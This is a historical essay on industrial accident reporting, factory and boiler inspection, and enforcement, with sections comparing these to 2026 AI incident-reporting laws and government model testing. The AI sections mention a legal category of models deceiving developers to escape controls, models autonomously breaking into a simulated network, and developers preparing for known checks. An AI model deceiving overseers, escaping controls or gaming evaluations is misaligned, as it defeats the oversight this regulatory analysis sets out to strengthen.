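Harriet Martineau attacked the definition of a reportable accident. She wrote that most of the accidents were so slight that nobody would have noticed them without the Factory Act's special register. About 700 were cut fingers, and a scraped thumb counted if it interfered with spinning for a day. She had a point, since *Household Words* had printed three-year totals from the inspectors' reports in which about 8,300 of the roughly 11,700 entries were listed as miscellaneous injuries.

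The remaining entries were serious. They included 1,340 broken bones, 1,287 fingers, and 142 hands or arms. Because the inspectors sorted injuries by type, a reader could exclude the cut fingers and still see the rest. In one six-month period, 21 people died, 28 lost an arm or leg, about 280 lost part of a hand and 250 broke bones. A low reporting threshold adds many minor injuries to the total, but sorting them by severity solves most of that problem.

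### American labour bureaus and the railway commission

American states often collected information about factories before they had laws regulating them. Massachusetts founded a labour statistics bureau in 1869. In its first annual report, in 1870, the bureau warned of "peril to life and limb from unguarded machinery" and called for detailed legislation. It asked again in 1875 and supplied a draft bill. The US Department of Labor attributes the 1877 Act to these requests and to pressure from organised labour. New Jersey's bureau said in its report for 1890 that it also hoped to persuade the public.

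Regular accident reports came later. In the mid-1880s New Jersey began requiring employers to report serious accidents, and in 1888 Ohio began requiring reports of all accidents. By 1897 only eight of the fourteen states with factory acts had a reporting rule.

Employers did not always report accidents, even when the law required them to. Minnesota made reporting compulsory in 1909, and its labour department took the unusual step of searching the state's newspapers for accidents and writing to any firm that had failed to report one. It also wrote to firms that reported no accidents. In September 1911 the labour commissioner asked a foundry, "Can it be possible that no accidents have occurred" in the past year? Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *A Prelude to the Welfare State*, found many such letters in the state's archives.

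The most influential early American accident statistics came from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal regulator of railways. Aldrich writes that the first of them, published in 1889–1890, showed conclusively how dangerous freight work was. Train crews died at about three times the rate of railway workers as a whole. They suffered 8.52 deaths per thousand workers in 1889, including 1.73 from coupling cars and 3.25 from falling off cars or striking overhead obstructions. The falls and overhead obstructions mostly endangered men who rode on top of the cars to work the brakes.

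Two tasks caused nearly 60% of the deaths in the most exposed group, and in 1893 Congress required brakes and couplers that addressed both. The Manchester chairman's average could not have supported such a specific law, because it did not separate out the people in danger or show the causes of death.

### Crystal Eastman's study of Pittsburgh

Crystal Eastman's *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910) was part of the Pittsburgh Survey, a private investigation of living and working conditions in the city. Eastman studied 526 deaths from a year of work accidents in Allegheny County, along with three months of injuries treated in hospitals. She began with the coroner's records, so she did not depend on employers to tell her who had died. She and her assistants then visited the families and questioned witnesses and employers.

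Eastman classified each death by its physical cause, such as a crane or a yard train. She separately judged whether the employer, the victim, a fellow worker or nobody was responsible. Managers had told her that workers' carelessness caused nearly all accidents, but she attributed only a minority of the deaths to the victims. She had to make these judgements herself, without the dead man's account. The physical causes were less open to dispute, and a mill could fix them regardless of who was to blame.

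To publicise the results, she printed a calendar of the year with the deaths marked on each day. A TU Delft poster on the history of safety science credits her with an early form of accident analysis because she linked deaths to particular machinery. It also puts deaths in the steel factories at one or two a day, but that was the rate for all work in the county. The steel mills had 195 deaths that year, or about one every two days.

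Her study counted deaths but gave no rate per hour of exposure. *How factories were made safe*, the version of Jason Crawford's factory history posted on the forum LessWrong, cites a federal report that put the 1907 death rate in iron and steel at about 2.2 per thousand full-time workers.

### Why payment brought reports in

Workers' compensation changed the figures far more than any earlier reporting rule. Fishback and Kantor collected counts from before and after the new laws. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides injuries by deaths:

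| | Deaths a year | Non-fatal injuries a year | Injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois coal mines, 1897–1906 | 118.7 | 492.4 | 4 |
| Illinois coal mines, 1919 | 145 | 7,652 | 53 |
| Iowa coal mines, 1906–1910 | 35.4 | 108.2 | 3 |
| Iowa coal mines, two years to June 1914 | 33 | 924.5 | 28 |
| Ohio industry, 1910 | 163 | 2,294 | 14 |
| Ohio industry, 1912 | 195 | 12,505 | 64 |

Illinois had about 87,000 miners by 1919, up from between 34,000 and 62,000 in the earlier period, but a larger workforce would have raised both deaths and injuries. Relative to the number of miners, deaths fell by roughly a third while reported injuries rose more than eightfold. Reported injuries rose so much because many earlier injuries had gone unreported, not because nonfatal injuries had become that much more likely.

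One firm's records show a similar pattern. At the Stonega Coke and Coal Company, which worked mainly in Virginia, serious accidents rose from 29 to 61 per million tons of coal after compensation began and minor ones rose from 111 to 232, while the death rate hardly changed.

Ohio's figures allow a rough comparison between ordering people to report accidents and paying them to. After the state tightened its reporting rules in 1910, reports of serious non-fatal accidents nearly doubled the next year, from 795 to 1,481. Once compensation was in place, they rose about fivefold to 7,344, although some of that increase may have come from employers getting used to the stricter rules.

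Fishback and Kantor attribute the jump to the incentives of workers and employers. Before compensation, an injured worker had little chance of being paid, and a complaint could mark him as accident-prone or troublesome. An employer who reported an accident drew the inspectors' attention and risked a fine. Compensation made it worthwhile to report almost any work injury that lasted beyond a waiting period of a few days to two weeks. Some of the new claims may have been exaggerated, or for injuries that men would once have worked through, but the old figures would still be incomplete.

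Because injuries were reported more fully under workers' compensation, before-and-after counts of non-fatal injuries cannot show whether compensation made work safer. Deaths are a better measure because they were hard to hide both before and after the change. Where recorded injuries fell despite better reporting, as they did in American steel, the real improvement was probably larger than the recorded drop.

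In April 1964, British officials compared successful claims for industrial injury benefit with the accidents that employers had reported to the factory inspectorate. About 38% of the accidents that seemed reportable were missing from the inspectorate's records. The benefit gave workers a reason to tell the ministry about their injuries, but employers had no similar incentive to report accidents to the inspectorate.

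### AI incident reporting in late 2026

| Scheme | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | No public register of reports |
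| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developer, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, defined as above | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No public register of reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to the Office of Emergency Services | Four types of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
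| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, to a new state office | A list close to California's | 72 hours | A yearly report by the office |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm, or near harm, involving an AI system | None | Every entry |

The EU's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems will produce few reports until the postponed rules for those systems take effect. The duty also covers deployers, so a hospital using such a system must tell the developer and the authorities if it discovers a serious incident.

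California's list of reportable incidents is narrow. It covers tampering with or theft of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Only this last item covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice would probably fall outside the list, so a year with no reports would be weak evidence of everyday safety.

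The AI Incident Database covers far more, but its volunteers and editors rely heavily on news stories. This resembles Minnesota's newspaper search, except that the database's staff have no power to make companies answer their letters. Incidents that interest journalists are likely to be overrepresented. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. More use of AI, more harm or more press interest could each have caused that rise.

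None of the legal duties to report has a trigger as simple as the factory rule about nine o'clock the next morning. A developer in the EU has to report only once it has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, so a firm that investigates half-heartedly may never have to report. Lawmakers could instead require reports of events that need no judgement about cause, such as a developer withdrawing a model or a deployer reversing a batch of automated decisions. This would produce many trivial reports and invite Martineau's objection, so regulators would have to sort them by severity, as the factory inspectors did.

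### A surgeon, a denominator and a payment

Under the EU Act, the developer investigates its own incident. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the cause. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to provide a way for developers and the public to report incidents, but does not require it to investigate the reports.

A modern counterpart to the certifying surgeon would need access to the system's logs, the exact version of the model and the instructions it was given. The UK's AI Security Institute has much of the necessary skill, but it generally relies on developers' cooperation. External auditors could also do the work, but an auditor who depends on a developer for fees is in much the same position as the Manchester surgeons who depended on the millowners. The remedy of 1844 would still work. The regulator would choose the investigator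 and exclude anyone with a financial interest in the firm. The government could also pay the fee, as it did under the 1878 Act.

Exposure would be technically easier to count for AI systems than it was in the mills. Developers already record how many conversations, tasks and users their systems handle, but none of these laws requires them to publish the figures alongside their incidents. The choice of measure would matter a great deal, because dividing incidents by all the conversations a chatbot has ever held would give a tiny number, which a developer could use as the Manchester chairman used his one in 17,000. The railway figures suggest dividing by the risky activity instead. That might mean counting mistaken payments per thousand purchases for an AI agent that can spend money, or missed urgent cases per thousand urgent letters for a system that sorts referral letters.

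Outsiders would need to see enough of the reports to check such rates. Morley could answer Martineau because the factory inspectors published their figures every six months. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which may make developers franker. But a yearly summary without company names will not let anyone compare two firms.

Payment is the hardest part to reproduce. A millworker knew that a machine had hurt her, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by an automated system may not know that the employer used one. Software companies pay outside researchers who report security flaws, under schemes called bug bounties, and some AI developers now also pay for reports of ways around their models' safeguards. These schemes reward people who look for faults, not people harmed by them. A fixed payment for an easily proved harm, such as a benefit wrongly stopped by an automated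 decision, would give victims a reason to come forward. The fund or insurer that paid them would also have to pass the claims to the regulator, or the regulator could miss many of them, as Britain's factory inspectors did in 1964.

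## Government inspectors and their powers

Accident reports reached inspectors only after somebody got hurt. To find dangers sooner, officials had to visit the mills, which they rarely did before 1833. The 1802 Act required local magistrates to appoint two visitors a year for the mills in their area. The *Factories Act 1833* states that the magistrates had not done this properly, which was partly why mills had been able to evade the law. The 1833 Act provided for four inspectors to cover the whole United Kingdom.

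### What the first inspectors could do

Parliament let each of the four inspectors make rules, enforce them and try offenders himself. The inspectors could enter any textile mill at any hour while it was running, question anyone inside on oath and examine the registers. Their rules bound every millowner, and they could impose fines of £1 to £20 with almost no right of appeal. The warrant printed with the Act even provided for an inspector to convict someone based on what he had seen himself.

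The inspectors' assistants, called superintendents, had much less power. The 1833 Act let them into the schoolroom and the counting-house but not into the manufacturing rooms, where the children worked.

The 1844 Act ended the inspectors' power to make rules and to try cases. Martin's study of the Lancashire inspector, *Leonard Horner*, notes that the inspectors had sometimes asked for such cuts to their powers, and that Parliament wrote their existing methods into the Act. Losing these powers weakened them most on machine fencing, where their circulars had no legal force.

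The number of assistants, now called sub-inspectors, rose from eight in 1833 to 15 in 1845 and 55 in 1878. The United Kingdom had 4,600 textile factories in 1850, so a staff of the 1845 size would have had about 240 factories per official. In the 1860s Parliament extended the law to many other industries, but the number of full inspectors fell. Horner retired in 1859 and nobody replaced him. According to Hansard, Grey told the Commons in 1861 that the government had appointed four more sub-inspectors. The two remaining inspectors became bitter rivals, and in 1876 a royal commission criticised the department's organisation.

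It was also hard to keep these officials independent. The first inspectors paid their travel costs out of a £1,000 salary, and they often dined and stayed with millowners on their rounds. In *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, Cawood (2020) describes a superintendent, Daniel Webster, who took money from millowners. Webster had twice persuaded the Home Secretary to transfer him before he lost his job in Horner's district. The 1833 Act allowed whoever tried a case to give half the fine to the person who had brought it. In 1837 Horner told his assistants never to accept a share, and to let people know that they had no personal interest in a prosecution.

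### From a visit to a fine

News of an inspector's arrival spread quickly. In a report from the late 1830s, reproduced by The Peel Web, Horner wrote that offenders then took "all means to escape detection". He thought a child had probably been hidden from him at one mill on earlier visits, without the owner's knowledge.

When Horner found an offence, he often began with persuasion. According to Martin, he dealt with missing age certificates and unposted notices by using his personal influence and getting the owner to promise to comply. He was readier to prosecute over long working hours, but usually only after an owner had broken a promise or plainly would not listen. Sub-inspectors could not decide to prosecute, so he made every such decision. In 1855, the year the millowners' association petitioned for his removal, he reported 2,867 visits and 28 cases he judged wilful, or about one for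 every hundred visits.

Local magistrates usually heard prosecutions, and in Lancashire they were often millowners. The witnesses tended to be workers whose jobs depended on the defendant. In 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworth firm of Bolton, which had a good reputation as an employer, for offences that included employing children without age certificates. The owners sat in court alongside the four magistrates, who dismissed three charges on technical grounds and convicted on three others. The fine was the minimum of £1 for each offence, or 60 shillings in total, plus 51 shillings in costs. Cawood concludes that it was cheaper to pay than to stop employing the children.

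Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840 and produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted employing a boy under thirteen illegally. The magistrates acquitted the firm because they judged the offence neither wilful nor grossly negligent, and fined the boy's father 20 shillings. A parliamentary committee criticised the Lancashire magistrates that year and proposed to bar millowners from hearing factory cases. In 1849 Horner was still complaining that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions. Some benches were stricter. At Bury in 1843, the magistrates held a firm's owners responsible for an offence by its overlookers and fined the firm 20 shillings.

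### Why inspectors prosecuted so few offences

The sociologist W. G. Carson argued in *The Conventionalization of Early Factory Crime* (1979) that officials came to treat breaking the Factory Acts as a normal part of business. Offences were common among respectable manufacturers, and consistent prosecution would have meant treating the country's most powerful class as criminals. Carson's evidence is the enforcement record. Inspectors found far more offences than they took to court, and they generally prosecuted only owners who seemed to have broken the law on purpose.

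Peter Bartrip and P. T. Fenn replied in 1980 that few prosecutions did not mean little enforcement. They pointed to the small staff, the effort each case took, the gaps in the law and the behaviour of magistrates. On this view, persuasion was a sensible use of limited resources, because an inspector who could get a mill to comply by talking to its owner had little reason to spend days preparing a case that might end in a £1 fine.

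Horner's figures fit both accounts. An inspector might have prosecuted only the wilful cases because he sympathised with millowners, or because he was short of time and wanted to win. The 1833 Act also gave him a reason to do so, since it let magistrates reduce the fine below £1, or drop the case, when an offence was not wilful or grossly negligent. This supports Bartrip and Fenn's explanation of Horner's choices. But Martin notes that interested parties often pressed for such escape clauses while bills were going through Parliament, which supports Carson's larger point about who shaped the law.

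Historians also disagree about whether magistrates systematically favoured employers. The title of A. E. Peacock's 1984 article called the prosecution of the Factory Acts between 1833 and 1855 successful, and Bartrip replied in *Success or failure?* (1985).

### Two inspectors in Toronto

Ontario provides a better test, because two inspectors with very different views enforced the same law in the same city. In 1887 the province divided Toronto between them at Yonge Street. Robert Barber, a manufacturer, covered the west side and the counties beyond it, and James Brown, a mechanic and union activist, covered the east. Over the next thirteen years Brown brought 31 charges and Barber brought three, according to Tucker (1988), in *Making The Workplace 'Safe' in Capitalism*. A third inspector, in the less industrial east of the province, brought one.

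The difference between Brown and Barber probably came from their beliefs, since both were short of staff and had far too much to do. Barber thought that most accidents came from workers' carelessness and that nearly all employers meant well. During the depression of the early 1890s, he excused some factories from alterations that he would have required in better times. Brown blamed unguarded machines, long hours and payment by the piece, and he distrusted employers' reports that a victim had been careless.

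Even Brown hardly used the courts to make machines safer. Ontario's inspectors recorded 207 deaths and 2,632 serious injuries between 1888 and 1900, but they never prosecuted an employer for the unsafe conditions behind any of them. In two cases where a boy was killed or badly hurt, they charged the employer with having no certificate of his age. All but two of the 35 charges concerned the employment of women and children or the hours worked in bakeries. One of the other two ended in a $2 fine for poor ventilation, and a higher court quashed the conviction in the other because the workplace had too few employees to come under the Act.

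Ontario's courts were less of an obstacle to inspectors than the courts Horner faced. They convicted on 20 of the 35 charges, gave the defendant time to comply in nine cases and acquitted outright in only three. Most fines were under $5, but inspectors had usually suggested amounts of that size.

Tucker accepts that the inspectors could not have relied mainly on prosecution. By 1901 Ontario had four inspectors for 6,543 factories with more than five workers. Margaret Carlyle, who dealt only with women's and children's work, inspected 986 factories in her first full year, more than any of her male colleagues. But he argues that the shortage was a political choice, since unions had asked for many local inspectors and the government had refused. He also thinks that persuasion worked badly, because the inspectors accepted ordinary industrial practice even when it was dangerous. The Ontario evidence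 supports Bartrip and Fenn on why prosecution was uncommon, but not on why it almost disappeared after fatal accidents, since three inspectors could have brought at least a few of those cases.

The inspectors also missed offences because workers were afraid to report them. Brown had met employers who said they would dismiss anyone who complained. Inspectors received letters signed with names such as "One Who Knows", and they usually toured factories with the owner or a manager beside them. Britain had a similar problem. According to official evidence of 1891–92, women workers made almost no complaints to its all-male inspectorate. The Home Office appointed its first two women inspectors in 1893, and Anderson (1922), in *Women in the factory*, recalls that one was greeted with "it is a lady this time, come and tell her everything". Anderson led the women's branch for most of its existence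 and was not a neutral judge of it, but her account suggests that who did the inspecting affected what workers were willing to say.

### Steamboat inspectors

The US Congress had tried inspection on steamboats almost forty years before any state passed a factory safety law. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed its first Steamboat Act that year. Federal district judges, who knew little about boilers, chose the inspectors. The Act barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from serving, which excluded many of the people who understood boilers. Britain's similar rule for certifying surgeons worked better because a town had doctors with no stake in a mill. The Act also did not define "safe", so standards differed from port to port.

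The Act of 1852 made the inspection rules more specific. Congress passed it 33 days after the *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson while racing another boat, killing at least seventy people. It listed the permitted boiler materials and required a hydrostatic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds. It also required pilots and engineers to have a licence. Inspectors no longer had to invent their own standards, but local officials still did the work.

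In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Estimates put the deaths at over 1,700. The boat already broke the 1852 rules because it was grossly overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler. Congress responded in 1871 by creating a central Steamboat Inspection Service, with uniform qualifications for its inspectors and authority to make safety rules, limit passenger numbers and investigate accidents. The rule-making power was like the one Britain's factory inspectors had lost in 1844, and it meant Congress no longer had to pass a new Act whenever boiler technology changed.

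### State factory inspectors

Of the fourteen states with factory acts by 1897, ten let inspectors order owners to guard machinery, according to the US Department of Labor. In 1887, New York's inspectors still lacked this power and complained that they "must now pass silently by plenty of dangerous machinery". Staffing also varied, and by 1897 New York had 26 inspectors, New Jersey seven and Connecticut one.

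Some states told inspectors to enforce the law but gave them no practical way to do it. Ohio's 1884 law set fines but no procedure for collecting them. Missouri told its larger towns to inspect their own factories, and the towns that acted at all gave the job to city clerks and police officers. Inspectors in other states had stronger powers. In Wisconsin, they took no further action against an employer who promised to fix a fault, but they gave one who refused to promise 30 days' notice before he risked arrest. By 1906 an inspector in Pennsylvania could shut down a dangerous machine by posting a notice on it.

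Nearly all the states preferred persuasion, whatever their powers. The US Department of Labor's *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance* gives the example of Indiana, where a drafting error in the 1897 law made the inspector doubt that he could enforce it. He made requests anyway and reported that employers carried out about 88% of them. Minnesota's inspector, who had almost no powers, claimed to get as much cooperation as inspectors elsewhere. Both inspectors were reporting on their own success, however. One New York inspector found that employers put off repairs until a second visit, which might not come for more than a year.

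Connecticut has the best figures. In 1890 its inspectors issued an average of 1.09 orders to guard machinery per factory visited, and by 1905 the average had fallen to 0.05. The share of factories breaking at least one rule fell from an average of 50% in 1887–1895 to 18% in 1897–1905, even though the law had become stricter. Some of this improvement came from machine makers, who by then sold most new machines with guards already fitted. Inspectors may also have looked less closely, since inspections rose from 250 to almost 2,000 a year.

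Inspectors probably influenced what manufacturers sold. An Ohio company advertised smooth collars for shafts by warning customers that state inspectors were rejecting the older kind, which had projecting screws that could catch a worker's clothes.

People who studied the state laws disagreed about how precise the rules should be. The US Department of Labor's *Critique of State Action* records that in Massachusetts some wanted exact requirements that an inspector could enforce, while others thought general wording would let him demand more.

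### A randomised test of inspection

None of these records shows what would have happened without inspectors. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012), comes much closer. California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, and the study compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen.

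The injury rate fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries, in medical bills and lost wages, fell 26%. The researchers used workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own injury logs, so better record-keeping after an inspection was less likely to distort the result. They found no sign of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival, though a modest compliance cost might not show up in those measures.

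A later study by the same three researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), found a similar effect in a federal programme that also chose some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The researchers estimated that the agency could have prevented about twice as many by choosing workplaces better. Ling Li and Perry Singleton's *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2019) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that triggered a federal inspection. It found fewer of the more serious injuries in the following year but no effect after that.

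The California experiment tested inspection as a whole, including the possibility of a fine, so it doesn't show whether persuasion alone would have worked. *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates*, by Amelia Haviland and colleagues (2012), compared inspections with and without penalties in Pennsylvania factories with 20 to 250 workers. Injuries fell by about 19 to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but the study found no such effect after inspections that didn't. The comparison was not randomised, and inspectors presumably fined the worse factories, which had more room to improve. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the Indiana inspector's confidence in requests that had no legal force.

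### Government testing of AI

AI now has government testers with considerable expertise, but their legal powers vary widely:

| Official body or scheme | Enter premises | Demand records | Order a change | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factory inspectors, 1833 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by making rules | Yes, acting as judge |
| British factory inspectors after 1844 | Yes | Yes | Only through notices, which owners could dispute | Only through magistrates |
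| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office, for general-purpose models | No, but it can demand access to the model | Yes | Yes, including withdrawal | Yes |
| US pre-release access framework, 2026 | By agreement | No | No | No |
| US export controls | For checks on exports | Yes | Yes, by restricting access or exports | Yes |

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and can get deep access to AI models when their developers cooperate. In December 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models some extra access. The Institute can design more demanding tests than a steamboat inspector could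 in 1838, but it has no legal power to delay a release or require a safeguard. After finding a danger, it is therefore in much the same position as Minnesota's factory inspector.

Voluntary access also limits what the Institute can check after a model is released. It needs the developer's cooperation to check that the model in public use has the same safeguards as the one it tested, whereas a factory inspector could return at night to see whether a guard was still in place. If developers knew when and how every check would take place, they could also prepare for it, as the mills did when they heard that Horner was nearby.

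In the EU, the AI Office has much stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. Fines can be as high as those for high-risk systems, and developers can also be fined for refusing to provide information or access. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Office will use them. For high-risk systems, national authorities will have powers closer to a factory inspector's, including unannounced visits, once the postponed duties take effect.

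American policy in 2026 combined a voluntary scheme with a severe sanction. In June an executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not a licensing system. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

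The threat of withdrawal probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, just as the prospect of a formal notice gave a Wisconsin employer a reason to promise repairs. But that employer knew what the inspector wanted and had 30 days to do it. The Information reported in November 2026 (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*) that the government would not publish details of its scheme, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass or whether officials treat companies alike.

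Withdrawing a model is also too drastic for most faults. It cuts off every customer, including those who use the model safely, so officials may hesitate to do it even when the model clearly needs a smaller change. Pennsylvania's inspectors could stop one dangerous machine and leave the rest of the factory running. A comparable order for AI might suspend a model's ability to make payments until the developer fixed a fault in how it checks them. The EU's AI Office can require such measures, but the UK's Institute can only recommend them.

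## Boiler inspection by private associations and insurers

Britain's factory inspectors could prosecute a millowner over an unfenced shaft but had no power over the boiler that drove it. The 1844 Act contained no rules on boilers. After a fatal explosion at Johnstone in 1851, the Scottish inspector, Sir John Kincaid, called it an accident "to which the Inspector's authority does not reach". Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* shows how private associations and insurers took on boiler inspection and helped to keep the government out of it.

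### How often boilers exploded

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch, and few exploded. In the early nineteenth century, engineers began using pressures above 30 pounds, which made engines cheaper to run. Many of the new owners did not understand the danger, and some boiler-minders put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Robert Baker, a long-serving factory inspector, doubted whether one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at. He knew of a twelve-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

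A parliamentary committee later collected these figures for Britain:

| Decade | Explosions | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1809 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1810–1819 | 12 | 52 | 36 |
| 1820–1829 | 13 | 28 | 21 |
| 1830–1839 | 42 | 77 | 118 |
| 1840–1849 | 104 | 209 | 338 |
| 1850–1859 | 248 | 486 | 588 |
| 1860–1869 | 483 | 710 | 926 |

Bartrip finds that deaths from boiler explosions rose faster than the horsepower of fixed steam engines from about 1840 to 1869. Some of the rise came from better recording and wider use of steam, and the early counts are almost certainly too low. Between 1863 and 1868 boiler explosions killed 390 people, far fewer than mining but more than the 244 passengers who died on the country's railways.

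A single boiler explosion could wreck a mill. In 1851, an explosion at a Halifax mill with 34 workers killed ten people and injured twenty. Neighbours were also at risk. When a boiler burst at a bobbin factory next to a school, the ruins buried 25 children in the playground, and eight died.

### What the inquests missed

Until the 1880s the only regular inquiry into an explosion was a coroner's inquest, held only if somebody had died. William Fairbairn, the engineer who had opposed strap-hooks, told the parliamentary committee in 1870 that jurors were not competent to understand explosions and that most of the witnesses knew even less. The verdict was almost always "accidental death", which ended the inquiry. Fairbairn thought owners often took it as "a licence for a repetition of neglect".

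An expert witness could change a jury's verdict. According to a biography on Electric Scotland, Fairbairn gave evidence after an explosion in Bolton killed fourteen people. He explained what was wrong with how the boiler was set up, and the jury returned a verdict of manslaughter against one of the firm's partners.

Coroners investigating fatal boiler explosions did not have to call an engineer, and nobody had a clear duty to pay for one. In 1869 an Oxford jury wanted a scientific investigation, but the coroner said he had no authority to pay the fees. The next year the government sent a surveyor to help the Portsmouth coroner, then refused to pay for an expert at Barnstaple. The Home Office and the Board of Trade, which investigated railway and shipping accidents, each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility. As a result, nobody routinely collected expert findings that could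 have revealed the faults explosions had in common.

### The Manchester association

At an inquest in Stockport in 1851, Fairbairn proposed an association, under local or central government, to keep registers of boilers. By 1853 he had ruled out government involvement. He and his supporters sent 635 invitations to steam users, and 271 had joined by the time the association formally began on 23 January 1855. It later became the Manchester Steam Users' Association.

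Fairbairn's main aim was safety, but he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Bartrip thinks Lancashire manufacturers, alarmed by the fencing campaign, probably exaggerated the threat of a boiler law.

Any firm within 35 miles of Manchester could join the association for a one-time fee of £2, plus 30 shillings a year for each boiler. Inspectors visited regularly and wrote a report after each visit, giving one copy to the owner and filing another. They could only advise, and the rules left all responsibility with the owner. The association lost no money if a boiler it had inspected blew up. Dickens praised the scheme, even though his magazine was attacking the same millowners over their shafts.

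### Why insurers had little reason to inspect

Some owners stayed out because the association offered no insurance. In 1859 the Steam Boiler Assurance Company opened in Manchester to sell insurance and inspection together, and others followed. The association's committee refused to do the same, arguing that insurance would cause more accidents by encouraging carelessness, an effect economists call moral hazard. But the association was losing business, and in 1864 it adopted a guarantee that was effectively insurance, accepting financial liability if a boiler it had inspected exploded.

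Boiler owners often took out a small insurance policy, perhaps for £100, to get a cheap inspection. The insurer then stood to lose so little that it sometimes did not think the inspection worth making.

A rough calculation suggests that inspection made business sense mainly when the owner paid for it as a service. Recorded explosions averaged 48 a year in the 1860s, and witnesses in 1870 estimated that there were 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, so the average boiler had between a one in 4,000 and a one in 2,000 chance of exploding in a given year. On a £100 policy, the insurer's expected loss was between sixpence and a shilling a year, compared with the association's annual charge of 30 shillings. Even on a £3,000 policy, the expected loss would have been only 15 to 30 shillings. Neglected boilers were more dangerous than average, but the insurer had to inspect boilers to find out which ones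 were neglected.

In 1879 the *Bradford Observer* proposed that an insurer that neglected to inspect should pay for all the damage. But for much of the century the law treated insurance against liability to the public as contrary to public policy. The association's guarantee also left open who should compensate injured workers and neighbours.

Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated that independent bodies were inspecting fewer than 20,000 boilers in 1870, at most a fifth of the total. The inspected boilers had a good safety record, but one witness suggested that the firms that paid for inspection would have looked after their boilers anyway. We therefore can't tell how many explosions the inspectors prevented.

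Inspectors also could not shut down a dangerous boiler. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy, but the chairman of Hiller's company knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Owners disliked stopping production for an internal examination. If they refused, the insurer had to drop the policy or inspect only the outside.

### The select committee and the 1882 Act

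In 1866, after a boiler explosion brought down a textile mill, the government sent an engineer, Robert Rawlinson, to investigate. He recommended that owners be required to have their boilers inspected by private bodies under government supervision, and that factory inspectors be able to see the certificates. He also wanted stokers to hold certificates of competence. Sir George Grey, who was Home Secretary again, favoured a bill, but none followed.

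In 1869, three MPs introduced a bill to make the Board of Trade register and inspect every boiler. The private inspection bodies opposed it, and directors of one insurer travelled to London to lobby MPs. The sponsors withdrew the bill without a debate. A second bill failed in 1870, but that year the Commons appointed a select committee on boiler explosions.

The committee had fifteen members at first and nineteen later. At least eleven came from manufacturing or merchant backgrounds, and nine represented Lancashire constituencies. The chairman, John Hick, was on the Manchester association's own committee. No trade-union official gave evidence. Witnesses proposed five systems:

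- compulsory inspection by private bodies that the government recognised
- compulsory inspection by district boards under a central board
- compulsory inspection by local government under Board of Trade rules
- compulsory inspection by central government
- voluntary inspection, with the threat of prosecution or compensation claims to make owners careful

In 1871 the committee chose the voluntary system. It thought preventable explosions were too rare to justify compulsion, and compulsory inspection would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. It wanted instead to make the owner of a burst boiler prove that the cause was beyond his control. It also wanted to let workers sue over a colleague's negligence, and to have every explosion investigated.

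Reversing the burden of proof was a good idea, because the owner knew far more about his boiler than an injured stoker or a neighbour did. It would also have brought the insurers more customers, since an owner with a recent inspection report could have defended himself more easily. But Parliament did not pass the committee's bill in 1871 or 1872.

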